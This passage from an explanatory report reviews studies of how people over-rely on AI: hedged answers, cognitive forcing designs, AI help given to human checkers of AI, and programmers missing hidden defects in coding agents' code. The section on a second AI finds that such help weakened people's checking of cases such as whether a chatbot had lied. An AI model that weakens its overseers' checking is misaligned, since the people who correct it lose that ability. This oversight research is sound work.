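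First-person hedges also lowered people's average willingness to use the search engine to 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for people whose AI never hedged. A company selling an assistant therefore has a commercial reason to avoid the wording that worked best. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of advice for designers, recommends first-person hedges but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users.

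People checked more answers themselves after a hedge. In the first-person group, they reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. But some of the reported checking was superficial. In the groups with AI, participants said they used their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. One participant explained that they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title gave the same answer.

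### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Making people doubt an AI's answer does little if they have already stopped thinking about the question, so some designs interrupt them before they can accept it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these "cognitive forcing" designs. In the first, people had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

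The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The comparison groups saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation and, in some cases, the AI's confidence.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
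| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs raised the catch rate from 8% to 27%, but people without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, so people must have accepted fewer of the AI's correct suggestions. Their accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to about 67%, calculated from the averages. The forcing designs might have lowered overall accuracy if the AI had been wrong less than a quarter of the time.

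The results for the three designs did not differ significantly, and the table combines them. The experiment therefore supports slowing people down in some way, but does not show that answering first works better than waiting. The trial by Everett and colleagues, described earlier, did not show an advantage for answering first either.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but neither difference was statistically significant. People who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an employer who chooses the design its staff rate highest may end up with staff who catch fewer errors.

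The benefit may also depend on how much a person enjoys demanding mental work. Among people who enjoy it, the forcing designs raised the share of answers that named both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. But both groups improved by similar amounts on the easier question of which ingredient to remove.

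Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. In another experiment it cites, people who saw only part of the AI's solution relied on wrong answers less than people who got no explanation, but those who saw the complete solution relied on them even less.

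A complete solution may help users catch errors when it makes the answer easier to check. In five studies with 731 people, also cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. Some of that research used mazes, where tracing a proposed route is easier than finding one. An explanation of why revenue fell doesn't save an analyst that effort if they still have to find the right line in the filing.

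Answering first is also impractical when a worker wants the assistant to produce a finished brief, because the worker would have to write the brief themselves. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* tested a less demanding alternative with 214 people on writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft, and some participants had to answer short questions about the plan before they could review the draft. One set of questions asked them to identify the plan's assumptions, and another asked how the result would change if a key step were different.

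The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most without increasing mental effort, but participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful. Asking both sets seemed no better than asking one, and possibly worse. In the case of the analyst's brief, asking which year's figures the plan assumed might have exposed the mistake before there was any fluent prose to read.

### Help from a second AI

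Another measure is to give AI help to the person who checks an AI. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* tested this in the experiment mentioned earlier, in which people caught fewer mistakes with such help. The experiment used 3,957 questions from eight collections, including whether a chatbot had lied, whether a planned action was unsafe and whether a factual statement was true.

People worked alone or with one of two kinds of help. In the first, Anthropic's Sonnet model offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the second, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The table gives the accuracy of the most common answer among three people, split by whether the model giving the help got the question wrong when answering separately.

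| | Alone | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Several answers: all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Several answers: Sonnet wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions: all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Smaller questions: Gemini wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points on the questions that the models got right, which is why the overall figures hardly changed. For every 1,000 questions, people working alone correctly answered about 127 that Sonnet got wrong, but only about 71 when they had Sonnet's list of answers. If people are checking in order to correct the model, the list removed almost half of their value.

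These comparisons are observational, because the researchers collected each condition in a separate study and could not establish that people were assigned to conditions at random. The people who worked alone may have differed from the others. A difference in general ability would not easily explain the pattern, however, because a more able group should also have done better on the questions the models got right, and the people working alone did worse on those.

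When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about lying, and 16% on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred. They would have done better by picking at random from three answers. They did not know which answer Sonnet preferred, so they may have found the rationale for that answer more convincing or been prone to the same mistake as Sonnet.

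People working with Gemini were supposed to do the parts that the model found difficult. But on one large set of questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so most people had nothing left to work out and only reviewed its answers.

Results also varied widely between collections. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is fair to treat groups differently, but Sonnet's list lowered accuracy by 26 points on factual questions. The helping model had no web search for the factual questions, although the version that answered separately did.

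An assistant may do less harm if it presents evidence without an answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* cites research by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. An assistant could likewise open the filing at the relevant line and leave the comparison to the analyst.

### Programmers and hidden defects

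Coding agents write and change programs with little supervision, and programmers can test the result by running it. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each use an agent for six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the code contained a hidden defect but passed the supplied checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions.

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should come to zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing with a cancelled charge would not reveal it.

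As noted earlier, participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. The next table shows where they lost the other 43.

| How far the participant got | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |

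More than half of the misses came from general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code without saying what to look for. A reminder to check would have done little for these participants, because they were already checking but needed to work out what could be wrong.

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 defects they missed, so they would rarely have asked for a second opinion. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with coding agents made no clear difference.

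After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and then completed three more.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required minimum | 92% | 91% |
| Tested a relevant risk | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the defect | 27.8% | 51.4% |

In the second round, people chose their checks better and understood the results better, but they did not check more often. Of the 15 people who produced evidence of a defect in the first round, 11 recognised it, compared with 19 of 20 in the second. The improvements in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant, but those in the earlier steps could have been due to chance.

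Seeing the results may have caused the improvement, much as feedback reduced reliance on the persuasive advisers described earlier. But every participant saw the results, so practice with the tasks could also explain the improvement. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect "a trap in the questions", a suspicion that might fade in a job where most code is sound.

Some tasks contained an obvious defect that made the supplied checks fail, and the effect of encountering one seems to fade fast. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after one of these tasks, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the true difference could be much smaller.

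### Twice as much code to review

At work, programmers also have to review many more changes than these participants did. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share later reverted (undone after being accepted) did not rise.

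The constant share of changes reverted is somewhat reassuring, because a large increase in seriously broken code would probably have raised it. But the same share of twice as many changes still means twice as many reverts. The share reverted can also stay the same while the share with defects grows, because developers revert a change only if they notice the problem, trace it to that change and decide to undo it instead of writing a repair.

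In this invented example, developers revert half of the defective changes they discover and repair the rest.

| | Before | After output doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Accepted changes with a defect | 20 (2%) | 60 (3%) |
| Defects discovered later | 10 | 20 |
| Changes reverted | 5 (0.5%) | 10 (0.5%) |

The defect rate has risen by half and the number of undiscovered defects has risen from 10 to 40, but the revert rate is the same. Developers handling twice as many changes might well discover a smaller share of the defects, as they do here. Some defects also take months to cause trouble, and developers sometimes revert changes without defects, for example when plans change.

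Dissanayake and colleagues planted defects of the kind least likely to lead to a revert, since the code ran and passed its checks. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect, so the difference does not show how much longer they spent looking for it. Still, a reviewer with twice as many changes to check in the same hours has, on average, half as long for each one.

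To find out what its reviewers miss, a company could have an experienced programmer test a random sample of accepted changes against their requirements. This would take time, and most of the code would be sound, but it would find defects that no user has run into yet.
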